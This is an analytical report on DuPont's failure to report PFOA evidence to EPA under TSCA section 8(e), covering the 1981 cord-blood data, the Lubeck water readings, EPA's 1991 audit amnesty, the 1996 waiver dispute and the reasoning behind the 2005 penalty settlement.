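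In Count 1, EPA charged DuPont with failing to report that PFOA crosses the human placenta. The evidence was the PFOA measured in the blood of the mother with the healthy baby and in the umbilical cord. EPA did not accuse DuPont of hiding evidence that PFOA causes birth defects, although people often describe the case that way. That charge would have been harder to prove, because EPA would have had to argue about whether two cases in eight meant anything. The placental charge avoided that dispute, and EPA already had animal studies on what PFOA could do to a developing fetus.

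### The water at Lubeck

DuPont's evidence about drinking water built up more slowly. The company began testing water around Washington Works in 1984. Employees reviewed the results at a meeting on September 11, 1991, and EPA later obtained the minutes. In 1984, groundwater flowing away from the plant contained less than 1.5 parts per billion of PFOA. Tap water in homes supplied by the wells at Lubeck, a nearby community in West Virginia, contained between 0.7 and 3.9 parts per billion, with the highest reading on August 8, 1991. Lubeck had also drilled a new well 2.7 miles from the plant, and by June 1991 its water already contained 2.4 parts per billion.

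The minutes record no large increase in concentration since 1987 and give the figures "from 2.0 to 5.9 ppb." If those are the starting and ending concentrations, the level had nearly tripled.

On June 6, 1991, a DuPont committee set a limit of 1 part per billion for PFOA in the drinking water of nearby communities. The company later stressed that this limit was provisional until February 1992. According to EPA's lawyers, employees began reviewing the water data on June 26 to decide whether section 8(e) required a report, and concluded that it did not. Gaber and colleagues describe a company review from that year in which the reason given was that "no health hazards exist based on the information we have." DuPont took more samples on November 19, and some again exceeded the limit.

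According to EPA's settlement memorandum, DuPont understood in 1987 that tap water exceeded its guideline. But the only guideline in EPA's allegations dates from 1991. DuPont had readings above 1 part per billion in 1987 but no such guideline to compare them with, so the case for reporting was weaker then than the memorandum implies. The company had both the readings and a guideline by the summer of 1991.

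EPA had suspended its guidance on contamination on June 20, six days before DuPont began its review, and told companies to make a reasonable judgment from the words of the statute. There was no official limit for PFOA either, so DuPont's own limit was the only benchmark available. Such limits usually include a margin of safety, so exceeding one by a factor of four does not mean that anyone will fall ill. But this limit was DuPont's own estimate of what its neighbors could safely drink, calculated just before the company decided that higher levels were not a hazard.

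DuPont had told EPA about the Lubeck wells once, in February 1990, when it sent the agency a plan for investigating contamination at the plant. The plan mentioned that the company had detected C8 in the wells. EPA rejected the whole plan as deficient, and the revised version DuPont submitted in December omitted the statement about the wells. DuPont argued in 2004 that the first version had put EPA on notice. The argument has some merit, because EPA received the document and someone there presumably read it, but the omission from the revised plan weakens it.

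In 1991, the "information we have" included not only the water readings but also a 1990 finding by a DuPont laboratory that linked C8 to testicular adenomas (benign tumors) in rats. In 1994, a DuPont report noted a "possible increase in prostate cancers" at a 3M plant that made C8 and recommended looking for less toxic replacements. Meanwhile, the company drafted a press release about the groundwater saying that C8 had no known ill effects in people at the levels detected. In 2000, Lubeck's water utility told its customers about the chemical and passed on DuPont's assurance that the company's own guidelines protected their health.

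### DuPont's defense of the blood data

In the litigation, more than twenty years after the births, DuPont gave its fullest scientific explanation for not reporting the human result. It had sent EPA a study in 1982 showing that PFOA crosses the placenta in rats. DuPont argued that the human result merely confirmed this and did not establish a substantial risk.

DuPont's expert, the physician and toxicologist Jonathan Borak, argued that any reasonably knowledgeable toxicologist would have expected PFOA to cross the human placenta. He called the cord blood result "neither toxicological nor informative" because it proved only that the fetus had been exposed, which the company had assumed when it took the sample. In his view, one measurement could not show what harm PFOA might do, how it might do it, or what level would be safe.

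EPA responded with two experts. Oscar Hernandez explained that toxicologists usually have to guess from animal tests what a chemical will do in people, and human data reduce the guesswork. Animal tests had linked PFOA with harm to the liver and to development, so evidence that it reached human fetuses suggested they might suffer the same effects. He thought EPA could have assessed PFOA sooner if it had received the data in 1981.

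David Gray argued that the result was not predictable, because PFOA is a large molecule that carries an electric charge in the body, and such molecules tend to cross the placenta poorly. In his view, the sheet showed that PFOA crossed readily. Borak replied that one sample, taken at one moment, cannot show how readily a chemical crosses the placenta.

Each of them was partly right, since a rate requires at least two measurements over time and one mother cannot represent all mothers. But the PFOA concentration in the cord blood was about 70 percent of that in the mother's blood. Unlike a rat study, that single reading shows that PFOA crossed the placenta in at least that woman, and it gives a rough idea of how much of her exposure her child shared.

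A simpler problem with the argument that the data were merely confirmatory is timing. DuPont had the human results in June 1981, and under the deadline then in force, it had to report them by early July. It did not send EPA the rat results until 1982, so when the report was due, the human data could not have confirmed anything DuPont had told EPA about the placenta. The argument might have excused the company from 1982 onward, but even then, EPA's guidance on corroborating evidence calls for a match in species, and the results DuPont had sent were from rats.

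The experts submitted these opinions in the dispute over DuPont's 1997 answer to EPA, where the question was whether the blood data counted as "known toxicological information." Judge Gunning decided that she needed to hear testimony before choosing between them, but the parties settled first.

### Were the levels too low to matter?

DuPont also told Judge Gunning that overwhelming scientific evidence showed that PFOA in water at 3.9 parts per billion or less posed no risk. It cited a panel of scientists from EPA and other agencies that had concluded a person could drink water with up to 150 parts per billion every day for a lifetime without expecting any harm. If EPA's own scientists had accepted 150, it was awkward for EPA's lawyers to call 3.9 a substantial risk. The judge treated the question as a genuine dispute that needed a hearing.

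However, DuPont made this argument in 2004, and its conduct in 1991 has to be judged by what it believed then, when its own limit was 1. The argument also focuses on the water, but the amount in the blood matters more for a chemical that stays in the body for years.

In *Serum PFOA Levels in Residents of Communities Near a Teflon-Production Facility*, Karstadt (2007) drew attention to ten residents whose water came from Lubeck. DuPont said this water had averaged about 0.5 parts per billion of PFOA in recent years, half the company's own limit. In 2004 the residents had between 15.7 and 128 parts per billion in their blood, with a mean of 67, compared with an American average of about 5. The residents said they had mostly stopped drinking the water about three years earlier.

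Karstadt suggests that their blood still reflected what they drank before that, as well as exposure from cooking, washing and homegrown vegetables. The same ten people had a mean of only 33.3 in 2002. It is odd for the level to double after people give up the main source, so differences between laboratories may explain some of the increase. Even the lower figure is more than six times the national average. DuPont did not have these blood tests in 1991, but it knew that the chemical persisted, since 3M's medical director had published data on fluorochemicals in workers' blood in 1980.

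DuPont accepted that PFOA damaged animals' livers but denied that this was very relevant to people. PFOA causes this damage partly by making liver cells produce more peroxisomes, small compartments that break down fats, and DuPont maintained that humans are not susceptible to this process. Toxicologists take such differences between species seriously, so DuPont had a legitimate reason to doubt that workers would suffer the same damage. Under EPA's guidance, though, a company should include such doubts in its report. The difference between species also did not explain the workers' abnormal liver tests.

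### What later research found

DuPont and the residents jointly chose three epidemiologists to form the C8 Science Panel. The panel used health information and blood samples from the community health project to estimate how much PFOA each person had taken in over the years. For each disease, the panel had to decide whether PFOA had a "probable link" to it, meaning that a connection was more likely than not among the residents.

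The panel's epidemiologists also studied 3,713 workers. Because some diseases develop slowly, they ran some comparisons that ignored any exposure in the ten years before a worker became ill. In these comparisons, workers with higher exposure had more ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel.

By 2012 the panel had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, but not birth defects. DuPont and Chemours later agreed to pay $670.7 million to settle more than 3,500 personal injury claims.

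Scientists have since revised some of these judgments. In *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, Grandjean (2026) compares the panel's findings with his own reading of the evidence and with a 2022 review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The panel considered PFOA, while the National Academies considered PFAS more generally. The table leaves out the panel's sixth link, to testicular cancer, which his comparison does not include.

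| Effect | C8 Science Panel | National Academies, 2022 | Grandjean, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | Probable link | Sufficient evidence | Sufficient |
| Kidney cancer | Probable link | Sufficient evidence | Sufficient |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Probable link | Suggestive evidence | Sufficient |
| Thyroid disease | Probable link | Suggestive evidence | Suggestive |
| Ulcerative colitis | Probable link | Suggestive evidence | Possible |
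| Changes in liver enzymes | No link listed | Suggestive evidence | Sufficient |
| Poorer growth of fetuses and infants | No link listed | Sufficient evidence | Sufficient |
| Weaker antibody response | No link listed | Sufficient evidence | Sufficient |

Grandjean is one scientist, and on some points he is more easily convinced than the National Academies. But he agrees that the evidence on birth defects is still thin. He finds that very few studies have examined the question, though a Chinese one suggested a link with heart defects.

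The eye damage in rats and babies, DuPont's most alarming evidence, has therefore not held up as a sign of what PFOA does to people. The less dramatic 1978 finding that exposed workers had higher liver enzymes has held up much better. The testicular tumors in rats also look more important now that the panel has linked PFOA to testicular cancer in people. Nobody could have known in advance which signals would matter, and that is a good argument for sending a regulator all of them.

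The legal limit for PFOA in drinking water has changed even more than the science. In May 2025 EPA announced that it would keep its 2024 limit of 4 parts per trillion but intended to give water utilities until 2031 to meet it, instead of 2029. The 1991 reading of 3.9 parts per billion from the tap at Lubeck was 975 times that limit. DuPont's guideline was 250 times the limit, and the level that the scientific panel considered safe was 37,500 times. These comparisons show that almost everyone badly underestimated PFOA, but not that DuPont knew better in 1991. They also depend on the new limit, which EPA set as low as laboratories could reliably measure.

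### One result at a time

Section 8(e) has to rely on companies to judge their own evidence, so it was up to DuPont to decide when its evidence had crossed the reporting threshold. Judge Gunning sharply criticized a similar arrangement in the dispute over the 1997 information request. Borrowing from an earlier ruling, she compared letting a company decide which information is relevant to "relying upon a fox to be completely objective concerning the number of hens."

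The surviving records suggest that DuPont assessed each result separately, and each had an innocent explanation on its own. Rats' livers respond differently from people's. The 31 workers examined were too few to support a conclusion, as were the eight births, and none of the workers was ill. The cord blood result came from one sample, and the amount of PFOA in the water was small. Most of these explanations are reasonable, but DuPont decided how many workers to examine and how many pregnancies to follow, so it could have studied more of both.

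This approach doesn't account for how weak evidence adds up. Suppose a toxicologist initially thinks there is a 9 percent chance (1 in 11) that a chemical harms people at the levels they encounter. Four findings then come in, each twice as likely if the chemical is harmful as if it is harmless. Any one of them alone raises the probability to about 17 percent, which a company could reasonably decide is not enough to report. If the findings are independent, all four together raise it to about 62 percent. A company that starts again from 9 percent for each new finding will never get above about 17 percent, however many findings it has. The numbers are invented, but EPA's example of the dizzy workers relies on the same reasoning.

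Combining evidence also has risks. In 1981, a careful person at DuPont who considered the eye defects in the rats and the babies together would have become very worried, partly because of a laboratory error. But a section 8(e) report can include doubts, and EPA would have learned of the error when the repeat study came out.

By the summer of 1991, DuPont's combined findings could have supported a much stronger report than any single result. PFOA harmed the livers of several kinds of animals and caused tumors in rats. It stayed in human blood for years and reached the fetus. It was in the water of families near the plant, at up to four times the level DuPont considered acceptable. The employees who met that September had seven years of water data to review. The cord-blood results were ten years old by then, and neither EPA nor Gaber and colleagues describe anyone at the company considering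 them together with the water data.

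## How much had companies left unreported before EPA's 1991 audit program?

When a company decides not to report a finding, the record of that decision usually stays in its own files, so outsiders cannot count how often this happens. EPA's 1991 Compliance Audit Program produced the closest thing to a measurement by inviting companies to search their files for studies they should have reported under section 8(e) and submit them for a fixed penalty per study. Companies submitted thousands of studies, and DuPont alone listed 1,380.

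### Why EPA offered a settlement

Before 1991, EPA had pursued missing reports one at a time. It brought cases against Union Carbide in 1984, Monsanto in 1989 and Halocarbon Products in 1990, each over a single study or piece of information, and all three settled. According to a judge's order attached to EPA's settlement memorandum, DuPont later pointed out that each settlement detailed how far the two sides still disagreed about what companies had to report.

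EPA thought that some companies were applying the wrong test. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), the notice that opened the program on February 1, describes companies that found a serious effect but decided not to report it. They carried out a full risk assessment, weighed the new result against everything else they knew, and concluded that it was not important. For example, a company might discount birth defects in animals because the mothers had also been ill, or nerve damage from an experimental chemical because it believed nobody had been exposed to the chemical.

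Companies complained that EPA had changed its reading of the law and left them liable for old decisions. They also said that the penalties discouraged them from reviewing past studies. EPA denied changing its reading, but it designed the program to address the complaint about penalties. The statute allowed penalties of up to $25,000 for each day of a violation, as Hathaway, Hayes and Rawson explain in *A Practitioner's Guide to the Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994). In theory, a company could therefore owe about $9.1 million for a study that was one year overdue, and more than $450 million if it found and reported fifty of them.

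### The terms

Under the program, a company paid $15,000 for each study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other study. In June 1991 EPA added a $5,000 charge for studies that companies had already submitted late. No company would pay more than $1 million in total. Even the $15,000 charge was less than the maximum penalty for a single day's delay.

In return, the company gave up its right to a hearing, and an official with authority to settle claims had to certify its final report. The agreement settled EPA's claims only for the studies the company submitted. If EPA later decided that a company had wrongly withheld a study, it could bring an ordinary case with ordinary penalties. EPA also warned companies that stayed out of the program that it intended to pursue violations actively.

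The first version of the agreement treated every study a company submitted as a violation of the act. EPA dropped this provision after hearing from industry. Under the new terms, set out in EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program Modification* (1991), a company neither admitted nor denied a violation. If the company broke section 8(e) again, EPA would count all the studies it had submitted as one previous violation.

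EPA also gave companies another year to submit toxicity studies, until October 30, 1992. The original deadline for all studies was October 29, 1991.

### DuPont's bill

According to the consent agreement that DuPont signed, 122 companies registered. Hathaway and colleagues count about 125 and say only that they submitted "thousands of studies." Penalties were capped at $1 million per company, so 122 companies could have paid at most $122 million. The total was probably far lower, since EPA recalls only "several" companies paying the full $1 million.

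DuPont was one of them. It submitted its final report in October 1992, and EPA worked out the bill as follows.

| Kind of study | Price per study | Studies DuPont listed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects in humans | $15,000 | 24 | $360,000 |
| Any other newly submitted study | $6,000 | 1,287 | $7,722,000 |
| Already submitted, but late | $5,000 | 69 | $345,000 |
| Total before the cap | | 1,380 | $8,427,000 |
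| What DuPont paid | | | $1,000,000 |

The $1 million cap reduced DuPont's bill by 88 percent, to an average of about $725 per study. The 24 human studies and 107 of the others would have been enough to reach the cap, so DuPont could add the remaining 1,249 at no extra cost.

DuPont's list would equal almost 7 percent of the roughly 20,000 substantial-risk submissions EPA had received from all companies by 2016, though the list counts studies rather than submissions.

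### Why 1,380 studies are not 1,380 violations

EPA worried from the start about a "data dump," in which companies would send it everything rather than use their judgment. Judge Gunning later noted that the $1 million cap may have encouraged this. Once a company had reached the cap, it could submit any other study at no extra cost and protect itself against a future case over that study.

A low price per study has a similar effect even without a cap. Suppose a company isn't sure whether a study is reportable, but expects a $100,000 penalty if it withholds the study and EPA later finds it and decides it was reportable. Paying $6,000 now is cheaper on average if the chance of that is more than 6 percent. If the company expects a $1 million penalty instead, the chance only has to exceed 0.6 percent. A careful lawyer would therefore tell the company to submit almost anything that looked bad.

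The count therefore cannot show how many of DuPont's studies met the legal test. DuPont didn't admit that any of them did, and EPA had agreed not to require an admission. EPA already had the 69 late studies, so DuPont was submitting the other 1,311 for the first time. Many of those may not have been reportable, but if even one in ten was, DuPont had failed to report 131 studies.

The count also excludes companies that never registered and studies that registered companies found but decided not to submit. DuPont submitted 24 studies of effects in humans, but EPA did not receive the 1981 blood results from pregnant workers until Bilott sent them in 2001. Either the people who searched DuPont's files missed these results or they decided that they were not reportable.

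Under the amnesty, companies may have reported less damaging findings more readily than the worst ones. It protected a company from EPA's penalties but not from lawsuits by workers or neighbors, and EPA made the submissions public except for what the company had claimed as confidential. EPA charged at most $6,000 for a rat study of an obscure solvent, but evidence that a chemical had reached employees' babies could cost a company far more in court. DuPont's missing blood sheet fits this pattern, though one document is not enough to establish it.

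The count also does not separate concealment from honest misunderstanding. EPA said that some companies might be misinterpreting the law, and Hathaway and colleagues, who represented industry, say that EPA and companies had not shared an understanding of what was reportable. The distinction matters for deciding who deserves punishment, but it matters less for judging how well section 8(e) worked as a warning system, because EPA lacked the studies in either case.

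A later audit suggests that companies other than chemical manufacturers also failed to report, and that the problem continued after 1991. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* describes a case against Hewlett-Packard, the computer and printer company, that began in 1998. Hewlett-Packard paid $112,750 for failing to notify EPA of a new chemical and agreed to audit its other facilities, with penalties for any violations it found capped at $600,000. In 2001 it paid the full $600,000 for violations of several parts of the act and submitted nine section 8(e) reports. EPA claims that each of the nine would have been a million-dollar case without the cap. That seems high, since by then EPA had never obtained more than $1 million from any company under section 8(e), even for more than a thousand studies.

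### The second half of the audit

The program led companies to ask what they had to report, and EPA could not tell them what to report about contamination of soil and water. In the spring of 1991, the Chemical Manufacturers Association asked EPA for more guidance on nerve damage and on releases to the environment. EPA agreed to have a panel of its scientists review the association's hypothetical cases, and hoped to publish the answers by early June, before companies had to register for the program.

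EPA published a reporting guide on June 20. In the notice announcing the guide, it suspended the parts of its 1978 policy that dealt with widespread contamination and with emergencies, because companies might misread them and report too much. Other environmental guidance, including the part on chemicals that build up in living things, remained in force. EPA told companies to judge contamination data by the words of the statute and reminded them that reporting was "a continuing statutory obligation." DuPont registered for the program about two weeks later.

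On September 30, EPA split the audit into two phases. Toxicity studies were still due in February 1992, unless a company obtained an extension. Companies could wait to submit their contamination data until six months after EPA published new guidance, which it expected to do in the spring of 1992. On that schedule, EPA would have received the old contamination data by the end of 1992.

EPA published draft guidance in 1993, received extensive objections, and issued another draft in 1995. On May 15, 1996, it told participants that they no longer had to search their files for contamination data. It issued the final guidance in June 2003, eleven years later than planned.

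As a result, the audit never measured how much contamination data companies had left unreported. It also never required DuPont to re-examine its water results from Lubeck, which the company had decided in 1991 were not reportable. In such a review, DuPont might have reached the same decision, but it would have known that EPA could bring a full case over anything it wrongly withheld.

### What did "predates" mean?

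EPA enclosed a revised agreement with its 1996 letter, and DuPont entered into it on June 27. EPA promised in the agreement not to bring a section 8(e) penalty case over contamination information that "predates the effective date of the final revised guidance." That guidance took effect in 2003. Count 2, EPA's charge over the drinking water, rested on DuPont's September 1991 review meeting and its samples from that November. If "predates" has its ordinary meaning, EPA had given up the right to bring Count 2 eight years before it filed the charge.

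DuPont asked Judge Gunning to dismiss the count for this reason. It argued that EPA had written the sentence and could easily have added a starting date. DuPont also cited EPA's covering letter, in which the agency said that it would enforce the new guidance "on a prospective basis only" and that "therefore" it would bring no case over earlier data. It also cited EPA's 2003 assurance that companies need not search their old files.

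EPA's lawyers replied that DuPont was confusing the audit with the law. In their view, the audit covered information from before the program began in 1991, while the ordinary duty to report continued throughout. EPA had postponed only the audit deadline, and DuPont's agreement stated that nothing in it excused the company from complying with the act. On this reading, the 1996 promise applied only from that year until the new guidance arrived, so DuPont had no protection for about five years before it, including for its water data from late 1991.

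The lawyers also relied on the next clause of the agreement, which promised not to charge companies for contamination studies they had already submitted during the first phase. They argued that this clause would have been pointless if EPA had waived every claim over older data. DuPont had a good answer, because companies that had submitted such studies automatically owed $6,000 for each, and a promise not to bring new cases would not have canceled those charges. The clause treated these companies the same as those that had waited.

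DuPont also argued, as a fallback, that even if the audit covered only past information, the cutoff should be February 28, 1992, the original deadline for submitting studies under the agreement it had signed. The amnesty would then cover the September meeting and the November samples. At different points in the case, EPA's lawyers proposed cutoff dates of February 1, June 28 and July 1, 1991, all early enough to leave Count 2 standing.

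Judge Gunning refused to decide the question without a hearing. She wrote that she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the revised agreement, which did not define several of its main terms. She also observed that EPA had changed its interpretation during the case, which suggested that the agency might not clearly understand its own document. But because DuPont had asked for an immediate ruling, it had to show that the waiver was unambiguous in its favor. It had not done so, because EPA's reading of the documents was reasonable.

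For the same reason, she refused to dismiss Count 2. DuPont had argued that the 1996 consent order already settled the matter, but whether the order covered the water data depended on what the waiver meant.

The judge stressed that she had not adopted either side's reading. She wanted to know whether EPA had ever brought a case against another participant over contamination data from 1991 to 1996, and whether any participant had reported such data, because this might have shown what both sides thought they had agreed to. The parties settled before she could hear the answers, and EPA later gave the uncertainty as one reason for accepting a lower penalty on Count 2.

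DuPont's reading seems more natural, because EPA's requires a starting date that does not appear in the sentence. EPA's reading would also, oddly, make companies safe for data from before 1991 and after 1996 but liable for the years in between, when EPA had withdrawn its guidance and was still trying to replace it. EPA's best point is that it told companies in June 1991 that the duty continued, and DuPont joined the program after that. This is a good reason to think that DuPont should have reported the water data in 1991, but a weaker reason to think that EPA had kept the right to penalize it after 1996.

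### Designing an amnesty

EPA was right to make the penalties low and predictable. Companies had said that the threat of huge penalties kept them from opening their files, and when EPA removed that threat, well over a hundred companies agreed to review them. EPA was also right to protect only the studies that companies submitted. A separate 1996 waiver allowed DuPont to argue that the amnesty covered its water data, but no such promise covered the blood results, which became the most valuable part of EPA's case.

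The cap is harder to judge. It probably led companies to send EPA many studies of little importance, but it also let a company with a great deal to report come forward without risking a ruinous bill. Replacing the cap with a small charge for each additional study would not have stopped companies from submitting unimportant ones, since even $500 is little compared with a large penalty. EPA could have managed the volume better by requiring each company to rank its studies by seriousness. The agreement called for a summary of each study but sorted the studies only by whether they involved effects in humans.

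EPA's worst mistakes were in timing and drafting. It opened registration before it had settled what companies should report about contamination, then revised the terms over five years through public notices, letters and individual agreements. It could have limited the amnesty to toxicity studies until the other guidance was ready. When it abandoned the second phase, it should have specified when a company must have obtained the data for the waiver to apply. Count 2 would have survived if the waiver had covered only data obtained before July 1, 1991, but not if it had covered data obtained at any time before the new guidance.

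## How did EPA find out, and how was the 2005 penalty reached?

On March 6, 2001, EPA received a package from Robert Bilott, the residents' lawyer, containing the blood results missing from DuPont's audit and DuPont's measurements of PFOA in local tap water. Bilott had obtained the papers through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other.

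In the lawsuit, unlike under section 8(e), an opponent looking for damaging information wrote the request, and DuPont could not withhold a document just because it thought the document unimportant. But a regulator cannot count on discovery, because it begins only if somebody sues, and a lawyer who finds evidence of a hazard has no general duty to pass it on.

### From the package to the first complaint

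EPA filed its first complaint on July 8, 2004, forty months after the package arrived. It spent part of that time addressing PFOA exposure. In 2002 it agreed with DuPont on an emergency order about drinking water near the plant. In April 2003, according to EPA (2004), it began working with DuPont, 3M and others to find out how PFOA was reaching people.

Outsiders pressed EPA for enforcement. *TSCA 8(e) Petition to US EPA*, a letter from the advocacy organization Environmental Working Group (EWG), asked the agency's administrator to investigate DuPont and warned that the missing studies might be hindering EPA's review of PFOA. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* says the group's 2003 petition triggered the investigation. The residents' lawyers also wrote to EPA's section 8(e) office. One of their letters, *TSCA Section 8(e) Reporting For PFOA* (2004),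 supplemented two from July 2003 with more information about what DuPont had known about the chemical's health effects. EPA had already had the central evidence for more than two years when those letters were written, so the agency seems to have needed some persuasion as well as the documents.

The July complaint had three counts. Two alleged that DuPont had violated section 8(e), over the blood results and the drinking water. The third concerned DuPont's incomplete answer to EPA's 1997 request. EPA brought that count under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the federal law on hazardous waste, because it had made the request under DuPont's waste permit.

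DuPont defended its answer by arguing that EPA had no authority to ask about PFOA, which was not on the agency's lists of hazardous wastes and constituents. It also argued that it had replied voluntarily and that EPA had not asked for "all" the information. EPA amended its complaint on October 13, 2004, to allege that PFOA was a hazardous waste despite not being listed. Judge Gunning thought EPA had the stronger argument about its authority, because neither the permit nor the regulation limited requests to listed chemicals. She left the question of whether this request was relevant to the permit for a hearing.

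### How three counts became eight

Within a month of the first complaint, DuPont received more blood results, which showed high levels of PFOA in twelve people who lived near the plant. Again, it did not report them. DuPont had the results by August 5, 2004, at the latest. EPA had extended the reporting deadline from 15 to 30 days in 2003, so the company had until September 4. Bilott sent the results to EPA on September 15. EWG complained to the agency that DuPont had missed a 15-day deadline, but EPA applied the 30-day deadline and counted the violation from September 5. EPA filed a second complaint over these results on December 6.

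The next day, DuPont gave EPA three studies from 1997 in which male rats had inhaled fluorinated chemicals as an aerosol. The studies were part of the forty-one boxes of PFOA papers that the company handed over in December and January, during settlement talks, without conceding that it had to report any of them. On December 20 it also submitted blood tests that a third party had done in 2002 on ten people who drank from private wells near landfills where DuPont had dumped PFOA. Only one of the ten had reportedly ever worked at the plant. These submissions led to four more counts, which EPA and DuPont settled without a third complaint.

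| Count | Information | When DuPont had it | When EPA received it, and from whom | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PFOA in a pregnant worker's blood and in the umbilical cord | June 15, 1981 | March 6, 2001, Bilott | TSCA section 8(e) |
| 2 | PFOA in household tap water above DuPont's own guideline | 1991, with readings going back to 1984 | March 6, 2001, Bilott | TSCA section 8(e) |
| 3 | The blood results in Count 1, omitted from a reply to EPA | June 1997, when DuPont replied | March 6, 2001, Bilott | RCRA |
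| 4 | Blood tests of twelve residents | By August 5, 2004 | September 15, 2004, Bilott | TSCA section 8(e) |
| 5 | Blood tests of ten people who drank from private wells | Not before August 13, 2004, according to DuPont | December 20, 2004, DuPont | TSCA section 8(e) |
| 6 | Rat inhalation study of a fluorinated chemical | By July 11, 1997 | December 7, 2004, DuPont | TSCA section 8(e) |
| 7 | Rat inhalation study of a second chemical | By July 11, 1997 | December 7, 2004, DuPont | TSCA section 8(e) |
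| 8 | Rat inhalation study of a third chemical | By August 29, 1997 | December 7, 2004, DuPont | TSCA section 8(e) |

Bilott supplied the evidence for the first four counts, and DuPont supplied the rest only after EPA had begun charging it.

The rat studies are the least known part of the case, partly because DuPont claimed the three chemicals' names as confidential business information. The consent agreement that settled the case explains why EPA thought the studies were reportable. A 1991 reporting guide classed a substance as extremely toxic if half a milligram or less per liter of air killed half the animals in a short test, and EPA alleged that all three chemicals met that standard.

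DuPont had retested the chemical in Count 6 in January 2002, at different concentrations, and reported those results within days. This suggests the company knew such results were reportable. Because of that report, DuPont could also argue that EPA had known about the danger since 2002, at least for that chemical.

### How EPA prices a late report

TSCA's maximum penalty for each day of a violation was $25,000 until January 30, 1997, then $27,500, and had risen to $32,500 by September 2004. When choosing an amount below the maximum, EPA must consider the seriousness of the violation, the company's history, and its ability to pay.

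Under EPA's nonbinding 1999 penalty policy, the amount depends largely on whether the missing report "directly disrupted" the agency's ability to deal with a serious risk. If it did, EPA seeks the maximum penalty for every day of delay. Otherwise, it generally divides the daily maximum by 30, so the penalty for a month's delay is about the same as for one day at the full rate. The total is not capped in either case.

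Count 1 ran from June 15, 1981, the date by which EPA believed DuPont had the blood results, to March 6, 2001. The agency charged $25,000 a day for 5,709 days ($142,725,000) and $27,500 a day for 1,495 days ($41,112,500), for a total of $183,837,500.

In December 2005, Nakayama (2005), the head of EPA's enforcement office, asked the Environmental Appeals Board to approve a settlement of all eight counts for $10.25 million in penalties. To justify such a large reduction, he had to explain in some detail how EPA might have lost the case.

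### Did the silence disrupt EPA's work?

EPA considered the blood results highly significant because it had no other human data on PFOA passing from mother to fetus. For a hearing on Count 1, it planned to call Charles Auer to testify about his efforts to get health data from DuPont and the rest of the industry (EPA, 2016). Auer was then director of EPA's toxic substances office and later co-wrote *Toxic Substances*.

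DuPont would have repeated its argument that the results were merely confirmatory. It could also have pointed out that no judge had ever imposed the full daily maximum for a section 8(e) violation. If Judge Gunning had accepted that DuPont's silence did not directly disrupt EPA's work, the penalty policy would have reduced the Count 1 penalty to $6,127,917.

EPA's conduct after 2001 would have helped DuPont here. The 2002 order required DuPont to provide other water or treatment only where PFOA exceeded 150 parts per billion, far above anything in the taps at Lubeck. EPA agreed to that limit when it already had both the blood results and the water data, so DuPont could fairly have asked what the agency would have done differently in 1981. But according to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*, the agency lowered the limit to 0.5 parts per billion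 in 2006, after the science had advanced. The highest reading at Lubeck in 1991 was almost eight times the new limit.

EPA's best argument was probably that evidence of PFOA reaching human fetuses could have helped it justify a testing order in the early 1980s. Those tests might have produced the evidence that EPA was still collecting in 2004. This is plausible, but it would have been hard to prove. Even Oscar Hernandez, EPA's expert, had claimed only that its work on PFOA "might have been more expeditious."

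### The five-year limit

Federal law normally gives an agency five years to seek a civil penalty, starting when the claim "first accrued." DuPont's deadline for reporting the blood results passed in the summer of 1981. On the simplest reading of the law, EPA's time to bring Count 1 ran out in 1986, fifteen years before the agency learned of the possible violation.

EPA could not rely on the argument that the five years should start when it discovered the violation. The federal appeals court in Washington had rejected that argument from EPA in 1994, in a case against 3M over missing notices for new chemicals and inaccurate customs certifications. But the court recognized an exception for fraudulent concealment. EPA argued that the exception applied to DuPont's answer to the 1997 request, and Judge Gunning thought this raised a real factual dispute.

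For the section 8(e) counts, EPA relied on the theory of a continuing violation. If the duty to report renews every day, the five-year limitations period begins only when the violation ends. The violation in Count 1 ended in March 2001, when EPA got the data from Bilott, so under that theory the July 2004 complaint was in time.

Whether a violation continues depends mainly on the wording of the duty. "Immediately inform" suggests a single act with a deadline, like registering for the draft, and DuPont cited a 1970 Supreme Court case about a man who had failed to register. But section 8(e) excuses a company only if it knows that EPA has been adequately informed, which makes more sense if the duty lasts until then. The law's purpose also supports EPA's position, because a warning about a chemical still in use is useful even if it comes years late.

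The Environmental Appeals Board had accepted continuing violations in earlier cases. In a case about hazardous waste permits, the Board said it was "fundamentally absurd" to stop penalizing a company after five years while it was still breaking the law. But the Board is part of EPA, and DuPont could have appealed its decision to a federal court, possibly the one that had ruled for 3M. That court had not decided whether 3M's violations were continuing, so nobody could be sure how it would rule.

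DuPont could also make the more modest argument that, even if the violation continued until 2001, EPA should collect penalties only for days within the five years before the complaint. That would leave the period from July 8, 1999, to March 6, 2001. EPA counted 603 days in that period, although there are 607, and calculated a penalty of $16,582,500 at $27,500 a day.

EPA's own delay had made this fallback much smaller. If EPA had filed in March 2002, a year after Bilott's package arrived, the five-year window would have reached back to March 1997. At the full rate, the penalty for four years of not reporting would have been about $40 million. Such a case takes time to prepare, but under DuPont's argument each further day of preparation reduced the possible penalty by $27,500.

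| How the two disputes come out | Penalty for Count 1 |
|---|---|
| EPA wins both | $183,837,500 |
| EPA proves disruption, but can collect for only the last five years | $16,582,500 |
| EPA can collect for the whole period, but does not prove disruption | $6,127,917 |
| EPA loses both, but the claim survives | $552,750 |
| The five-year limit bars the claim altogether | $0 |

EPA did not publish the fourth figure, which is simply $16,582,500 divided by 30.

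### What the settlement implies about EPA's chances

EPA and DuPont agreed to settle the first four counts together for $10 million in penalties and $5 million in projects. EPA's calculations for Counts 2, 3 and 4 add up to about $1.4 million, so most of the money was for Count 1.

EPA told the Board that it believed it would have won on both disruption and the continuing violation, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the penalty. If EPA had an even chance of proving disruption and, independently, an even chance of collecting for the whole period, the average of the first four results in the table would be about $52 million. The average would fall to $10 million only if EPA's chance on each point were a little under one in five.

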